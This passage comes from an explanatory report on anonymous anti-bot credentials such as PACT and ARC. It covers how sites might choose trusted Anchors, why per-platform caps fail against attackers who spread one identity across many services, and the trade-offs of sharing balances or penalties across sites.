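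PACT would let every Moderator choose its Anchors. rud.is doubts that this would stop a few large companies from dominating, and predicts that token farming would push sites back towards hardware checks controlled by device makers. Mozilla opposes those checks, but acknowledges that sites may choose only well-known Anchors if they cannot judge new ones. It proposes encrypted statistics that would show how much abuse came through each Anchor without exposing any visitor. It is hard to predict whether sites would accept small Anchors even then. Thubron (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic*, notes that the criteria for vouching are still unclear and might disadvantage some browsers.

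### Adding up counts from several platforms

Even with a perfect per-person cap on one platform, a person gets a fresh allowance on the next. The attacker who loses money on a $100 identity at one service would earn $125 from it at four services and $625 at twenty. This is hard to prevent because the pseudonyms that protect privacy by stopping companies from tracking people also stop them from adding up one person's messages. An ARC credential also gives its full allowance, by design, at every site that can verify it.

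Sites could share a count of a user's actions without sharing the user's name. PACT lets several sites use one Moderator, and the user's credential then holds a single hidden balance for all of them. A shared cap of 50 messages a day would hold the attacker to 50 across all twenty services, but it would also restrict an honest person who sends three messages a day on each. Sharing the consequences of abuse seems more practical. Under PACT, bad behaviour on one site can reduce a visitor's access to every site with the same Moderator. However, a mistaken accusation could reduce an innocent person's access just as widely, and a Moderator that covered much of the web would be another powerful gatekeeper.

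Anonymity also hinders investigators. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* states that anonymous authentication cannot support allow lists, deny lists or audits of a bot's behaviour. Anonymity would also have made it harder for OpenAI to recognise the Kenyan operator and warn Anthropic. Shared balances would not fully replace such warnings, because companies that handle different parts of a campaign count different things. A model provider might record two requests for batches of 50 posts, while a social network records one post from each of 100 accounts.
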